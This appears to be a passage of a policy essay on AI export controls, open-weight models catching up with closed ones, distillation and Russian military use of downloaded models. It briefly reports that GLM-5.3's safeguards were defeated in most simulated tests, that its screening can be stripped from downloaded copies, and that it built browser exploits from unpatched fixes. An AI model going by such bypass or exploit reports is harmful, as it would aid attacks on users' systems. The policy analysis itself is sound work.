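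Similar abilities soon became available in other models, first with safeguards and then without effective ones. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the other model behind the April jump, went on sale that month, though AISI does not say that it equalled Mythos Preview. In June Anthropic began selling Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos with extra safeguards. Five months after the Mythos announcement, Fasano and colleagues wrote that GLM-5.3, which anyone could download by then, was also strong at building complete attacks.

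Fasano and colleagues work at Anthropic, which has an interest in showing that its caution gained time and that a competitor was careless. But a US government assessment also ranked GLM-5.3 first among open-weight models for hacking, and Epoch AI puts the gap at six to seven months, close to Anthropic's five. Withholding the model therefore seems not to have delayed the arrival of an open-weight model with similar abilities, since Z.ai built its own, but to have given defenders about five months to work before that happened.

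How much those months helped depends on how quickly people install security fixes. In October, according to the same Epoch AI page, GLM-5.3 used Firefox fixes that were public but had not yet reached users to build working attacks on six releases of the browser, for roughly 1,000 dollars each. A vulnerability that a Glasswing partner had found was still open to attack until the fix reached users' machines.

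Z.ai delayed publishing GLM-5.3's parameters, citing safety. A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, called this a first for a Chinese laboratory, according to *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026). Z.ai also said that it had added systems to screen requests and monitor the model, and had trained it to reject malicious tasks. Someone running a downloaded copy can leave out the screening and monitoring. The training offered little protection, since simple techniques defeated the model's safeguards in 64 to 100% of Anthropic's simulated tests.

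### Russian use of open-weight models

Open-weight models are also available to armies that Western companies are not allowed to supply. Bondar reports that Russian developers adapt Llama from the American company Meta, the French model Mistral, and the Chinese models Qwen and DeepSeek for government and military applications. These general-purpose models are separate from the small vision programs on Russian drones.

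Russia's national AI strategy, updated in 2024, names the United States and China as the leaders in AI and acknowledges that Russia has limited access to advanced computing. Russia therefore chooses to concentrate on applying models that others have built. A sales ban on hosted models delays such a country only by the time it takes open-weight models to catch up, and perhaps by less, since a staff officer does not need the newest model to search documents.

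Bondar's evidence shows that Russian developers use these models, but not how much the models help in the war. The strategy's target of raising the country's computing capacity from 0.073 exaflops to 1 exaflop by 2030 suggests that a lack of computing power still holds Russia back (an exaflop is a billion billion calculations per second). The parameters are free to download, but running a model for a whole ministry takes a lot of chips, which are under export controls.

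### Distillation

To distil a strong model, a developer sends it many questions, collects the answers and trains a weaker model to produce similar ones. The developer never sees the strong model's parameters. Answers that include the strong model's reasoning are especially useful because the weaker model can learn the steps as well as the result. The technique is common and not illegal in itself, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using it to build competing products.

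In February 2026, Anthropic linked roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts to Chinese laboratories including DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, according to Tom's Hardware. In April, the White House accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" distillation.

Neither the two accusations nor the other public evidence shows how much of the Chinese laboratories' progress comes from distillation. If most of it does, cutting off access would lengthen the open-weight lag a good deal. Counts of fraudulent accounts show that someone was collecting answers, but not what a Chinese model would have scored without those answers. Epoch AI's average lag was about three months from January 2023 to October 2025 and four months in early 2026, after Anthropic's stricter rule. Such a small change could be chance, and Anthropic was only one of several sellers. Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months ahead of Amazon's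 Ergo. That lead could come from distillation, but it could equally come from Moonshot being better at making open-weight models.

A ban on sales to Chinese companies is also a weak defence against distillation, because a laboratory can collect a model's answers through resellers or buy answers that others have collected. Withholding a model from nearly everyone works better, since outsiders can't train on answers they never see. Still, Z.ai built GLM-5.3 within five months without open access to Mythos Preview, though it may have learned from other strong models that were on sale, including Fable 5.

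### American controls on models

The United States first tried to control the export of AI model parameters in January 2025, with the AI Diffusion Rule. It covered closed models trained with more than a set amount of computing. According to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, companies could not export the parameters to arms-embargoed countries such as China and Russia. Elsewhere, only companies based in the closest allied countries could store them, and only in data centres that met strict security standards. These storage conditions were the part of the rule meant to prevent theft.

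The rule exempted open-weight models and any closed model less powerful than the best open-weight one, as the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg explains. The exemption worked like an automatic test of foreign availability, of the kind that President Clinton refused to apply to encryption in 1996. Controls on a closed model would have ended as soon as an open-weight model caught up with it, which would have taken around four to six months on Epoch AI's figures.

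The AI Diffusion Rule never had much effect. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, and did not enforce it in the meantime. The Commerce Department has since formally repealed it, according to Gayed's *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (December 2026). The repeal presumably removed the control on parameters too. The remote-access rule of November 2026 covers rented chips, so it doesn't apply to a Chinese user of an American company's model.

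In between, the same administration briefly imposed the strictest sales ban any AI model has faced. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving access to its Fable and Mythos models to any foreign person anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees in the United States. The order followed a report that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic said the weakness was minor and other models shared it.

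Anthropic could not separate foreigners from Americans at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone. On 26 June the Commerce Department exempted certain trusted partners from the requirement for Mythos 5, the more restricted model, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* reported that the department lifted the controls on 30 June after Anthropic agreed to security commitments. Access to Fable 5 began to return the next day.

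The order completely stopped lawful hosted access for 19 days, which no arms embargo can match. It also showed how blunt such a ban is when the seller doesn't know who its customers are, a weakness that resellers also exploit. Buyers had an alternative, because Z.ai released GLM-5.2 to its subscribers on 13 June, the day after the order. Lambert (2026), in *GLM-5.2 is the step change for open agents*, thought Z.ai was taking advantage of the moment. GLM-5.2 was not a full substitute, at least for hacking. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged that it was probably the best open-weight model in that field at its release but still well below the strongest closed American models.

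The order also rested on uncertain law. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had said that using software remotely is not an export, and Congress was still considering a bill that would give the department power over remote access. A customer with employees in Canada sued. When the order was lifted, it was still unsettled whether the department had the authority to issue it. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) called the order's breadth unprecedented and warned that, without broader safety rules, the government might be left with only private, one-off orders.

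Since then Washington has mostly relied on cooperation. A voluntary White House programme reviews certain closed models for hacking risks, but reportedly not open-weight ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Mozilla, which campaigns for open software and so is not neutral, says in *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) that the government debated a ban on open models that summer and decided against it. The decision is not surprising, because most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese and an American ban could not stop their developers from publishing them.

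The Chinese government could probably stop those developers from publishing. According to Raschka's December figures, the best open-weight model was Chinese and three months behind the closed models, while the best American open-weight model was six months behind. If Chinese developers stopped publishing, everyone who relies on open-weight models, including the Russian army, would have to wait about twice as long for each new capability, at least until someone else filled the gap.
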